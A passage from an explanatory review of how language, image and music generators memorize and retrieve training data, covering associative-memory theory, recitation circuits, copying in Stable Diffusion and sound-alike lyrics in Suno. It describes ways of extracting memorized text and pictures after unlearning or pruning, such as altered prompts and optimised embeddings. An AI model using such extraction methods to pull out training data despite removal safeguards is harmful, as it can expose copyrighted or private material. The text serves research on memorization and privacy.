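These substitutions could be misdirected retrieval on a small scale. The passage the model produced was 4.4 times as likely as a random one to be among the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt. If a random passage has a 10% chance of being in that group, about 44% of the substituted passages were in it, and more than half were less similar. Some of the less similar passages may be well-known ones that the model produces whenever a prompt points to the book, which would make them closer to default output. In either case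 the prompt still led to the right book, so the finding doesn't show that a description of one novel can produce text from another.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a mark that researchers can detect while the model processes text on another subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they recorded the model's internal state h for each of the first five tokens, and for each position j they calculated

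δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each sample and leaves the change that fine-tuning makes regardless of the text. To interpret δ, the researchers identified the words it made most likely and added a multiple of it to the model's internal states while the model answered everyday requests.

They did this with 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating a false fact as true, giving risky financial advice or keeping a word secret. In the translated lists, 20% to 80% of the top words related to the purpose of the fine-tuning. A model trained on false facts about baking produced "culinary", and adding δ made it answer a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. Another model was trained only on lists of numbers generated by a model that favored cats. Its δ produced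 "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the lists contained no words for animals.

To check that people weren't reading too much into these words, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With this material and five questions to the models, the agent got the general purpose right for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The method recovered subjects, formats and some details, but the evidence shows only a resemblance to the training text, not word-for-word recovery.

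The likely cause is a shortcut. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the change along δ:

new h = h after − P(h after − h before)

where P keeps only the component that lies along δ. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as they should if the lean towards baking had been getting in the way. The third, a Gemma model, gave no clear answer because almost any replacement disrupted it.

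Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the trace much weaker. Even one ordinary document for every ten on the narrow subject clearly weakened it, although some models then learned the intended false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace that the method could detect. Minder and colleagues therefore warn researchers against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinarily trained models.

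That warning applies to some of the planting experiments too. Borkar and colleagues put email addresses in every passage, so their model may have produced addresses after unrelated prompts because of the same kind of constant tendency. A chatbot whose training data contains a few addresses among billions of other documents might produce them much less often. *Hubble*'s planted text is scattered thinly through ordinary web pages, so its models are better suited to measuring how often this happens. Researchers could give both models in a pair the same everyday prompts and count how often each produces planted passages.

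## How a prompt selects stored text inside a language model

The training experiments show that a model can store a text without reciting it, but they don't explain how a prompt selects one of the many texts stored in the same weights, or how it could select the wrong one. The theory of associative memory, which is decades older than language models, offers an explanation for both. Measurements inside real models support only part of that explanation.

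### Memory that works by similarity

An associative memory adds all its items together in one shared set of weights, instead of keeping each in its own place as a filing cabinet does. It finds an item by its similarity to the input, so a partial or damaged input can still retrieve the whole item.

A famous example is the Hopfield network of 1982. Its units each have the value +1 or −1, and the weights W between them encode the stored patterns. To recall a pattern, a user sets the units to a damaged copy of it, and each unit then switches to the sign of its weighted input:

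xⱼ ← sign(Wⱼ₁x₁ + Wⱼ₂x₂ + … + Wⱼₙxₙ)

Repeated updates bring a Hopfield network to rest in a state that can represent a stored pattern. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* applies the same theory to image generators. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* gives the original network's capacity as about 0.138 patterns per unit, so 1,000 units can store about 138 patterns. Later versions with sharper update rules can store far more, and attention in a language model is mathematically a special case of these later versions.

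Another version stores pairs. The key k of each pair is a list of numbers that describes a situation, and the value v is what the memory should return in that situation. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, add all the pairs into one matrix. Given a query q, the matrix returns

(k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (k_N·q)v_N

Each dot product k·q measures how similar a key is to the query. If keys and queries have length 1, the dot product is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are at right angles. The memory therefore returns a blend of everything it holds, weighted by similarity.

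Part of every layer in a language model has nearly this form. After attention has gathered information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network processes each token's internal state x separately. In a common design it computes

v₁ max(0, k₁·x) + v₂ max(0, k₂·x) + … + vₘ max(0, kₘ·x)

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) summarises a 2021 interpretation of feed-forward layers in which keys detect patterns in the text and values raise the probability of particular next tokens. Zhong and colleagues add that attention is a temporary memory of the current prompt, while the feed-forward weights store what the model learned in training.

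On this view, the model turns the prompt into an internal state, which acts as a query that selects stored text. Each lookup affects only the next token, so a 50-token passage takes at least 50 rounds of lookups, each with a slightly different query.

### When two keys overlap

Suppose a memory holds two items, a psalm with the key (1, 0) and a recipe with the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their similarity is

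1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

If the query is exactly the psalm's key, the memory returns 1 × psalm + 0.6 × recipe. The psalm wins, but the memory has partly recalled the recipe too. Now suppose that someone words the request differently and the query becomes (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the psalm's key is 0.8, and its similarity to the recipe's key is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The recipe now wins, although the request was meant for the psalm.

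The wrong item can also dominate the output when the query exactly matches the right item's key. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a model's weight matrices as weighted sums of such pairs, so some items can be stronger than others. If the recipe has a weight of 2, querying with the psalm's own key returns 1 × psalm + 1.2 × recipe. If the recipe has a weight of 10, it dominates the output for almost any query that resembles its key at all. From outside, this would look like default output. In this simple memory, default output and misdirected retrieval therefore differ only in degree. The more common a text is, the less a prompt has to overlap with its key to retrieve it.

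In a real model, each further copy of a text in the training data adds less weight than the one before, because training changes the model less as its predictions of that text improve. A thousand copies therefore wouldn't give a text a thousand times the weight.

### How interference grows

With more items, the overlaps add up. If the keys point in random directions in d dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them averages 1/d. Zhong and colleagues calculate that for N items the ratio of unwanted to wanted output, measured by squared length, is about

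N ÷ d

With 100 items in 1,000 dimensions, the unwanted part is a tenth of the wanted part. With 1,000 items the two are equal, and bringing the ratio back to a tenth takes 10,000 dimensions. Keys at right angles to each other would avoid the problem, but only d of them fit in d dimensions, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out. A memory that holds more than d items must therefore have overlapping keys.

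A feed-forward layer does slightly better than this simple memory because it sets negative matches to zero, which halves the ratio to N ÷ 2d. Attention does much better because its exponential function magnifies small differences in similarity. By this calculation, a model is more likely to confuse items it learned in training than items in its prompt.

A language model can also tolerate a good deal of noise, because the right token only has to score higher than every other token. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved how many random pairs a d × d matrix can hold under this rule. The right item scores about 1, and the scores of the wrong items spread around 0 with a standard deviation of about √n ÷ d, where n is the number of items. The highest of the wrong scores is roughly

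√(2n ln n) ÷ d

and retrieval starts to fail when this reaches 1, which happens at d² = 2n ln n. For d = 1,000 and 10,000 items, a typical wrong score is 0.1 and the highest is about 0.43, so the right item wins comfortably. The limit is about 46,500 items, though the formula is exact only for very large memories.

The formula also describes how such a memory fails. Most wrong items remain weak, and the error comes from the one that overlaps most with the query. The stored keys determine which item that is, so the same query produces the same error every time, as one would expect from misdirected retrieval.

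Real keys are not random, though. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) divides retrieval error into a part that a larger memory reduces and a part that depends on how similar the representations are. If a model represents two pharmacies in nearly the same way, making the model bigger may not stop it from confusing their phone numbers.

The theory is a weaker explanation for the strangest reports because it predicts confusion between similar items, such as two pharmacies or two companies with similar names. An everyday sentence would bring out a Bible passage only if the passage had a very high weight or the model represented the two as similar for reasons a reader can't see.

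### Which words in the prompt control the recitation

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt works as a key to a whole passage. Stanford AI Lab's article on the Harry Potter variants is based on this paper. They made two copies of partly trained Pythia models and continued training both. The training data for one copy included 256-token sequences from web pages published after Pythia's data was collected, while the other copy was trained only on the ordinary data.

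They then gave the first copy a prompt that led to a memorized sequence. For each token of the prompt and each layer, they replaced the model's internal state with one from random text. If this changed the next memorized token, that token depended on the replaced state. If the prompt selected the whole passage, every recited token should depend on the prompt.

Many of the recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, and the share that depended on it shrank as the recitation went on. In the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*, the word "thank" depended on the model's middle-layer state for the name "Dursley". Stanford AI Lab explains that the word "much", three tokens later, depended only on "thank" and "very". Elsewhere, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and an object on its verb. A model uses these links in any text, memorized or not.

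The method replaces only one internal state at a time. If several prompt tokens carry the same information, replacing the state for one of them may change nothing, and the test will class the recited token as independent of the prompt. The true share of dependent tokens could therefore be higher than measured.

Huang and colleagues moved internal states from a copy of a model that had seen the text into a copy that had not. This often made the second copy produce the next memorized token or two, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second copy used its own weights for the next step of the computation. Even without any transfer, the second copy correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens.

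These results suggest that the model stores only some of a passage's tokens and predicts the rest from its general knowledge of language. They rule out the simplest form of the theory, in which one key retrieves one document, but are compatible with a form in which each token needs its own lookup, which can succeed or fail.

### Where the text is stored

If a passage were stored in a specific part of the weights, researchers could find that part and observe what activates it. In 2024, Niklas Stoehr and colleagues looked for such parts in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They found that memorized paragraphs affected the lower layers most, and that one attention head in those layers seemed important. The head attended mainly to rare tokens, which would be useful for picking out a passage because few texts share them.

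Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier argue in *Guess or Recall?* that this result mixes guessing and recall. A model can complete a passage by guessing, because the prompt makes the rest predictable (as when a list of file names follows a pattern), or by recall, because it has learned that particular passage. To see whether the two look different inside a model, the researchers trained image-recognition networks to classify maps of which tokens attend to which in three sizes of Pythia.

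The networks separated guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages well. Their lowest score for any category was 89.0% on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. With an older scheme that sorts passages partly by how many copies the training data contains, the lowest was 64.7%. Guessed passages stood out in the lower layers, where tokens attended to earlier repetitions of the same pattern, and recalled passages in the last layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. Just over half of the passages that Stoehr and colleagues used were code, so the attention head they studied may have been helping the model to guess.

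The high score is less impressive for guessing than for recall because Dentan and colleagues define a guessed passage partly by its overlap with the prompt, and that overlap almost automatically produces visible stripes in an attention map. Recall is whatever remains, so it may include several mechanisms. The method finds patterns that accompany memorization but doesn't test what causes it.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about location by studying how Pythia models learn. They broke down the effect of each training step on the model's error on a given text:

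change in error = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × cos θ

Here cos θ is positive when the update improves the prediction of the text and negative when the update worsens the prediction. Sensitivity measures how strongly the error responds to any change in the weights.

For memorized texts with more than five copies, updates from the rest of the training data had a negative cos θ from early in training. Training on other texts kept overwriting them, mainly in the lowest four layers, and each new copy repaired the damage. This resembles the interference in the psalm and recipe example, except that it builds up during training. For memorized texts with five copies or fewer, cos θ stayed near zero, as if the model stored them in directions that other updates rarely affected. Huang and colleagues would explain many of these rarer texts differently. They inspected such cases and found templates,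 near-copies and predictable sequences, which ordinary training would keep reinforcing.

Eichin and colleagues also tried to remove memorized text from a Pythia model with a billion parameters by zeroing the parameters that had contributed most to memorizing their sample. Changing at most about 0.02% of the parameters brought exact recitation close to zero and hardly affected the model's predictions of other texts. In models of up to a billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses recitation in larger Pythia models and in GPT-2 XL.

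This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can cleanly separate memorized text from general ability. Much of the conflict may come from how Eichin and colleagues tested for memorization. They counted a text as memorized only if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly, so a single wrong token made it count as forgotten. Even before any parameters had changed, 10 to 20% of the texts on an existing list of memorized sequences failed this test, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

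Huang and colleagues tested three earlier removal methods more demandingly, trying about a thousand altered versions of each prompt and keeping the longest match. For two of the methods, the share of passages that the model could still recite in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the altered ones. Removing a small set of parameters can evidently stop some prompts from retrieving a text while leaving the text in the model. Eichin and colleagues did not establish how well their removal method withstands altered prompts, so it may also leave the text in the model.

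### How many words make a cue

How easily a prompt could reach the wrong text depends on how much of the prompt has to match. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) varied this amount by training small models on artificial sequences in which one, two or three tokens of the prompt together determined each token of the continuation.

The models were fastest at memorizing sequences that needed one token as a cue and slowest at those that needed three. Attention helps explain why, because its total weight is fixed and several cues have to share it. In a one-layer model, the highest average weight on a cue was about 0.60 with one cue token and about 0.16 with two. With three, the model no longer attended clearly to all of them.

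A false match is also more likely when the model needs fewer tokens to identify a passage. With a vocabulary of 100 equally common tokens, a random prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of containing the right token in a given position. The chance falls to 1 in 10,000 if the model needs two tokens and to 1 in a million if it needs three.

Álvarez Lucendo found, however, that models memorized Wikipedia texts at nearly the same speed whether or not each text had a unique token in a fixed position. He suggests that ordinary prose offers so many overlapping cues that one more makes little difference. That would also explain why the prompt with Mr and Mrs Slytherin still produced the sentence about the Dursleys, since the rest of the prompt contained enough cues. The same redundancy could also let an unrelated prompt retrieve a text through several weak resemblances, but these experiments did not test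 that.

### How recitation sustains itself

Once a model has produced the first few words of a memorized passage, those words cue the next ones, much like the opening supplied in a prefix test. A prompt therefore only needs to trigger those first few words.

Suppose that after an unrelated prompt, the first token of a passage has a probability of 0.01. The next three have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the passage becomes easier to recognise, and each of the remaining 46 has a probability of 0.99. The probability of all 50 tokens is

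0.01 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 0.001

The model would recite the passage about once in a thousand attempts, almost entirely because it is unlikely to produce the first four tokens. Once those are in place, it would finish the passage 63% of the time.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied separately how recitation starts and how it continues. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recited perfectly from a 50-token prompt, then shortened the prompts until the recitation failed, to find points where a single token determined whether the model recited the passage. After one biography prompt, shortened to end in "is a South Korean fencer", the model preferred "who", which led to new text, over the full stop that would have led into the memorized article.

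They then searched for the smallest set of connections between the model's components that could account for its behaviour at these points. They found 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, for the token that starts a recitation, and 14 for continuing one already under way. Disrupting the 141 connections also stopped the model from continuing, cutting its accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to about 13%. The 14 connections had much less effect on whether a recitation started.

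This fits the self-cueing account, because continuing appears to be simpler than starting. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the search method only approximates the effect of each connection. The results also depended on using carefully matched pairs of texts. When Lasy and colleagues disrupted the connections in cruder ways, the small sets of connections no longer accounted for the model's behaviour.

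Attempts to remove text from a model show this more clearly. One model was trained to forget a Shakespeare sonnet, and when prompted with the first three lines, it produced other text. When Stanford AI Lab extended the prompt by several lines, as far as "Feed'st thy light's", the model continued correctly with "flame with self-substantial fuel". The training had stopped the opening lines from triggering the rest of the poem, but later lines still triggered the text that followed them.

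If recitation is a chain in which each token helps cue the next, breaking some links during training should prevent it. *Apertus* describes training with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation used to adjust the model. Those tokens remain in the input, but the model gets no direct training to predict them. When it later has to predict one, a wrong prediction removes part of the cue for what comes next. *Apertus* reports no word-for-word recall of planted book passages, even after 128 exposures and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

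Self-cueing also explains how GPT-2 drifted from its own text into stored documents, and it may explain jumps between documents. If two documents share a stock phrase, the last few tokens fit both, and the model may continue with either. To keep reciting the right one, it must use information from further back as well as the neighbouring tokens.

### What a trace of misdirected retrieval would have to show

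None of the studies described here traces a naturally occurring case in which a model's components retrieve text the prompt didn't point to. Huang et al. and Lasy et al. prompted models with a passage's opening or an altered version of it, so they knew in advance that the prompt pointed to the right text. Research on attention sinks examines a different failure, in which the prompt loses its influence.

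A trace would need a case that recurs. The few everyday sentences that might repeatedly bring out the same passage in Comma or OLMo 3 would be good candidates, because the training data is public. The passage must also be more likely after that sentence than after others. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a ratio that researchers could adapt for this purpose:

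P(passage | prompt) ÷ P(passage)

The denominator is the passage's average probability over many other prompts. If a passage has a probability of 0.001 after one sentence and 0.0005 on average, the ratio is only 2, and default output is the more likely explanation. A ratio of 1,000 would mean that something in the sentence selects the passage.

The trace should concentrate on the first few tokens of the passage. Because of self-cueing, later tokens may depend only on the ones before them, and would then look the same whatever had started the recitation. To find what started it, researchers could replace the model's internal states for the prompt, one group at a time, with states from a sentence with the same format but a different subject. The format would be a hidden cue if the passage still began after they had replaced every state that carries the subject, and the subject would be responsible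 if it did not.

That would show which part of the prompt matters, but not that the model had confused it with something else. To show confusion, the sentence would also have to produce an internal state similar to the one produced by the passage's real opening, and both states would have to activate the same components. Moving the sentence's state into a neutral prompt should then make the model start the passage, and disabling the shared components should stop it from doing so after either the sentence or the real opening. The sentence should not produce the passage in a model that was never trained on that passage, such as the untouched half of a *Hubble* pair.

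Even after a successful trace, a sceptic could argue that whatever the sentence and the passage have in common is a hidden cue. Planting a passage in the training data would make the question easier to settle, because researchers could pair it with a randomly chosen subject and then test whether prompts on neighbouring subjects lead the model to reproduce it.

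## Memorized images and songs reached from unrelated prompts

Image generators are useful for studying how a prompt selects a stored item, because a copied picture is easy to recognise and researchers have a list of several hundred prompts that produce one. Most of the work uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022 trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web pictures. Newer models, whose developers removed more duplicates from the training data, tend to copy less.

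### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns by predicting the damage done to pictures. In each training step, the software mixes a training picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so at the highest t almost none of the picture remains. The model receives the noisy picture, the value of t and the caption, and training adjusts it to predict ε. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each step, often over 50 steps.

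A text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into a text embedding, which consists of 77 lists of numbers, one for each token. The diffusion model uses attention to decide how much each part of the picture draws on each list. At every step, the software also runs the model with an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference:

noise removed = N(empty) + s × (N(prompt) − N(empty))

Here N is the model's prediction, and s is often about 7.5.

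Most prompts give a different picture for each starting noise, but a memorized prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt tends to be larger for memorized prompts. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) reports that the size of this difference at the first step, averaged over four starting noises, is larger for a memorized prompt than for an ordinary one 99% of the time.

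Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, a network that recognises copies of pictures. It scores how similar two pictures are, much as the embedding model in Barbero and colleagues' study did for texts, and identical pictures score 1. Some studies count anything above 0.5 as a copy, while others require 0.7. The lower threshold produces some false matches between pictures with simple textures, and the higher one misses many partial copies, such as a picture that reproduces a room but changes the painting on its wall.

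### Captions that led to a different picture

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 captions from its training data and compared the outputs with 12 million of the training pictures. About 170 outputs had a similarity score above 0.5, and none of them matched the picture their caption came from. In one case, the caption named a castle, but the closest match was captioned as a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan.

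The model had copied an object and the background, not the golfer, and changed only the painting, so this is less clearly cross-wiring than it looks. Both captions also give a title and an artist's name, as an online art shop would, so the caption format is a plausible hidden cue. Another result from the same study supports this. When a prompt described some wall art and ended with "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training data.

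Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found more such cases. Of 153 copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion, 71 matched the picture paired with the prompt and 37 matched a different training picture. The other 45 were template copies, in which most of the picture is the same but one detail varies, such as the colour of the carpet in a furniture advertisement. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, explain that prompts that produce the last two kinds of copy tend to share a sentence pattern and a few words. The model associates the shared words with the pictures and gives little weight to the words that differ.

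These experiments used training captions, which probably raises the rate of copying. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, therefore ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100,000 prompts written by real users. They searched roughly 40% of the training data for matches, and about 1.2% of the outputs had a similarity score above 0.5. Some of these were false matches, and the search must also have missed some copies. A few prompts didn't mention what the copied picture showed. Their example is a prompt for a flower made of fire, which produced a near-copy of a picture of orchids, although that prompt was still related to the picture because orchids are flowers.

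Unprompted output seems to be a less important source of copying in image models than in language models, which copied most when they had no prompt. Somepalli and colleagues report that image models trained without captions often don't copy at all unless the training set is small. In their fine-tuning experiments, copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own accurate description. However, *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers recovered 1,280 training pictures from models that take no prompt and were trained on CIFAR-10, a small image collection.

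Duplication in the training data affects memorization of pictures, as it does of text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered pictures from Stable Diffusion most often when the training data contained at least 100 copies, although the researchers searched specifically among duplicated pictures. Hong and colleagues found that some memorized layouts appear on the web more than 100 times in different colours. Removing exact duplicates would miss these templates.

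### Pictures that came back after removal

If a model stored each memorized picture in a few weights, developers could delete those weights. Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, attempt this. NeMo switches off neurons in the layers that connect the text to the picture if they respond unusually strongly to a memorized prompt. Wanda works on another set of layers, where it sets to zero the 1% of weights that seem most important for memorized prompts.

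In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pictures were really gone. They used the standard list of 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Of these, 112 produce near-exact copies and 388 produce template copies. The main results concern the 112. They counted a picture as still memorized if at least one of ten outputs scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original.

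After pruning, the original prompts seldom reproduced the memorized pictures. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in the text embedding directly, over 50 optimisation steps, so that the model became better at removing noise from the memorized picture. They call this method DoRI.

| Model | Pictures reproduced from the original prompt | Pictures reproduced after optimising the embedding |
|---|---|---|
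| Without pruning | 98% | not needed |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

A single step recovered 73% of the pictures after NeMo. Stable Diffusion v2.0 gave similar results on a smaller set, with recovery rates of 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

These optimisations began at the embedding of the picture's own caption, close to the old cue. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore tried 100 random starting embeddings for one memorized picture. All 100 led to the picture within 50 steps. Starting from the captions of 100 non-memorized pictures also worked. The final embeddings stayed near their starting points and were, if anything, further apart than before, so the triggers for this picture were not clustered around its caption.

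The researchers also compared activations inside the model. Different embeddings that produced the same picture led to activations about as different as those from prompts for different memorized pictures. When the researchers used Wanda to choose which weights to remove for each embedding, the lists overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's lists seemed to overlap more, but this was partly because it found nothing to remove in three of the seven layers, which the researchers counted as perfect agreement.

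### Is an optimised embedding just another cue?

One objection to this evidence is that the optimisation uses the target picture at every step, so the embedding could end up containing a description of it. A text embedding for Stable Diffusion is large enough for this, with 59,136 numbers compared with only 16,384 in the compressed picture the model works on. If the embedding did describe the picture, the model's ability to reproduce it would not be evidence of memorization.

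Kowalczuk and colleagues confirm that this can happen. With 1,000 steps, they made the model reproduce every one of 100 ordinary photographs it had not memorized. What distinguishes memorized pictures is how little optimisation they need:

| Target picture | Steps needed for a reliable copy |
|---|---|
| Memorized | about 10 |
| Made by the model itself from an ordinary caption | about 200 |
| Photograph that the model had not memorized | about 500 |

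The 50-step limit comes from this comparison. Within 50 steps, the model reproduced between 0% and 2% of non-memorized pictures, depending on the test. Their average similarity score rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so 50 steps transfer much of the information about a picture, but not enough to copy it. When the model reproduces a memorized picture, the rest of the information must come from the weights.

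The row for the model's own pictures is especially useful because the model had already drawn them once, so it could produce them. They still took about 20 times as many steps as memorized pictures.

A remaining weakness is that the memorized pictures and the controls are different pictures. According to Hong and colleagues, many memorized pictures show commercial products, and a product on a plain background may be easier to specify than a street scene. The best control would be the same picture in a model that was not trained on it, like the unmodified model in a *Hubble* pair.

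In another experiment, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to produce similar but different pictures when given optimised embeddings. Afterwards, 50 optimisation steps recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures. Those pictures had not changed, so simplicity alone can't explain why they had been easy to reach. However, the fine-tuning trained the model to resist this kind of embedding, so it may have blocked the method as well as removing the pictures.

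The control answers the objection well enough to show that pruning left the pictures in the model. But the output was still cued, because the researchers used the pictures themselves to shape the embeddings. Duan and colleagues recovered text from a language model using random noise, which contained no information about the text.

It is also unclear whether a real prompt could have the same effect. The search starts from a random embedding, but the one that finally produces the picture is no longer random, so it may not be comparable to an unrelated prompt. In a space with 59,136 dimensions, a short move in exactly the right direction can have an effect that an equally short random move almost never has. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried an existing method that searches only among real tokens, and it found no prompt that brought a memorized picture back after pruning.

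In models without pruning, many real prompts can lead to one picture. Hong and colleagues collected 3,000 prompts for the first version of Stable Diffusion that produced only 151 memorized pictures, about 20 prompts for each. But they made many of the prompts by varying ones that already worked, so the collection shows that a prompt doesn't need the exact wording to produce a memorized picture, but not that it can be about a different subject. A better test would use thousands of ordinary captions, without optimisation, and check whether some repeatedly produce a memorized picture of something else.

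Template copies are harder to judge. With a measure that scores the foreground separately, optimised embeddings recovered 35% of them after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% of non-memorized pictures. The gap is still large, but the rate for non-memorized pictures is no longer close to zero.

### The empty places at the end of a prompt

A prompt for Stable Diffusion v1.4 always fills 77 token positions. A start token comes first, followed by the words, an end-of-text token and padding in the remaining positions. In this version, the padding consists of more copies of the end-of-text token, which the user never types or sees.

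Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested which of these places the model relies on when it copies. They took 458 prompts that consistently reproduce a training picture, set parts of the text embedding to zero, and used the SSCD score to compare each new output with the model's original output.

| Part of the embedding set to zero | Similarity to the original output |
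|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 0.95 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Padding | 0.07 |
| End-of-text token and padding | 0.04 |

Removing the padding changed the image almost completely, but much of it remained when only the words were removed. The end-of-text token made little difference by itself, presumably because the padding contains dozens of near-copies of it. All the previously reported memorized prompts are under 40 tokens long, so each leaves more than 30 positions for padding.

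The text encoder explains this. It processes the prompt from left to right, and each embedding can draw on everything before it. The end-of-text token and the padding come after all the words, so their embeddings summarise the whole prompt even though the tokens have no meaning of their own. CLIP was also trained to match the end-of-text embedding, rather than the embeddings of individual words, to the right picture.

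The padding is therefore a hidden cue, but it can't select a picture by itself, since every short prompt has it. The words select the picture, but most of their influence reaches the diffusion model through the padding. Zeroing the word embeddings is therefore not the same as deleting the words from the prompt, because the words have already shaped the padding by then.

Kim and No conclude that the word embeddings contribute very little to copying, which is somewhat too strong. Without the word embeddings, the average similarity was 0.42, below their 0.5 threshold for a copy, so the typical output was no longer a copy. Setting dozens of embeddings to zero also gives the model an input unlike any in its training. A gentler change supports their main claim better. When they filled the padding with exclamation marks instead of end-of-text tokens, similarity fell to 0.14, and the pictures matched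 their prompts as well as before.

Attention measurements also support this for exact copies. Ren and colleagues found that with ordinary prompts, the start token receives over 80% of the model's attention on average across prompts. This resembles the attention sink in language models, since the start token contains no information about the prompt. With memorized prompts, attention moves to particular words, the end-of-text token and padding. Exact copies depend more on the end-of-text token and padding, while template copies depend more on the words their prompts share.

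The padding explanation therefore shouldn't be extended to all copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that reducing attention to the end-of-text token helps prevent exact copies but is counter-productive for template copies. If template copying depends on a few shared words, there is no reason to expect a change at the end of the prompt to stop it.

Kim and No also point to Stable Diffusion v2.1, which uses a neutral padding token and makes almost no exact copies. They credit the padding rather than the removal of duplicates from the training data. But v2.1 differs from v1.4 in its text encoder, padding and training data, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these changes. Training two models that differ only in the padding token would isolate its effect.

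### Lyrics that sound like a famous song

*Bob's Confetti* studies nonsense lyrics as a cue for music. Its title comes from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", with "mom's spaghetti" changed to "Bob's confetti". The researchers gave lyrics like this to Suno, a commercial song generator. An AI model that accepts audio then scored how similar each result was to the original recording, from 0 to 1.

The paper's headline result for sound-alike lyrics is an average of 91% over melody, rhythm and harmony, but its results for 11 individual songs average only about 76%. The table includes both versions, along with paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound.

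| Lyrics | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike, headline comparison | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sound-alike, average of the 11 songs | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Melody scores ranged from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for PSY's "GENTLEMAN". "Lose Yourself" scored 0.56, slightly below the average for paraphrases. Sound-alike lyrics had the clearest advantage in rhythm, where even the lowest-scoring song reached 0.48. Lyrics with the same syllables and stresses fit the same rhythm, so some of the similarity might arise without any memory of the song.

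The comparison groups are small, with eight paraphrased songs and six songs with random lyrics. They also don't show whether sound is the cue. In a check of three samples, 60% of the distinct words across the altered and original lyrics appeared in both. The paraphrases changed the words and the sound together, so the model could have recognised the shared words instead. For three of the four K-pop songs, which had some of the highest scores, the altered lyrics were 95% to 97% similar to the originals in sound, so they can't have changed much. A useful control would keep the shared words but break up the rhymes and rhythm.

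Lyrics that sounded more like the originals tended to produce closer copies, but the correlation was weak (0.24 to 0.40) and not statistically significant, so sound may not be the main cue. The altered lyrics of "HUMBLE" were among the poorer imitations, yet the melody scored 0.90 for similarity to the original. "Let It Be" had a much better imitation and scored 0.45. How well Suno had memorized each song may matter more, but its training data is not public.

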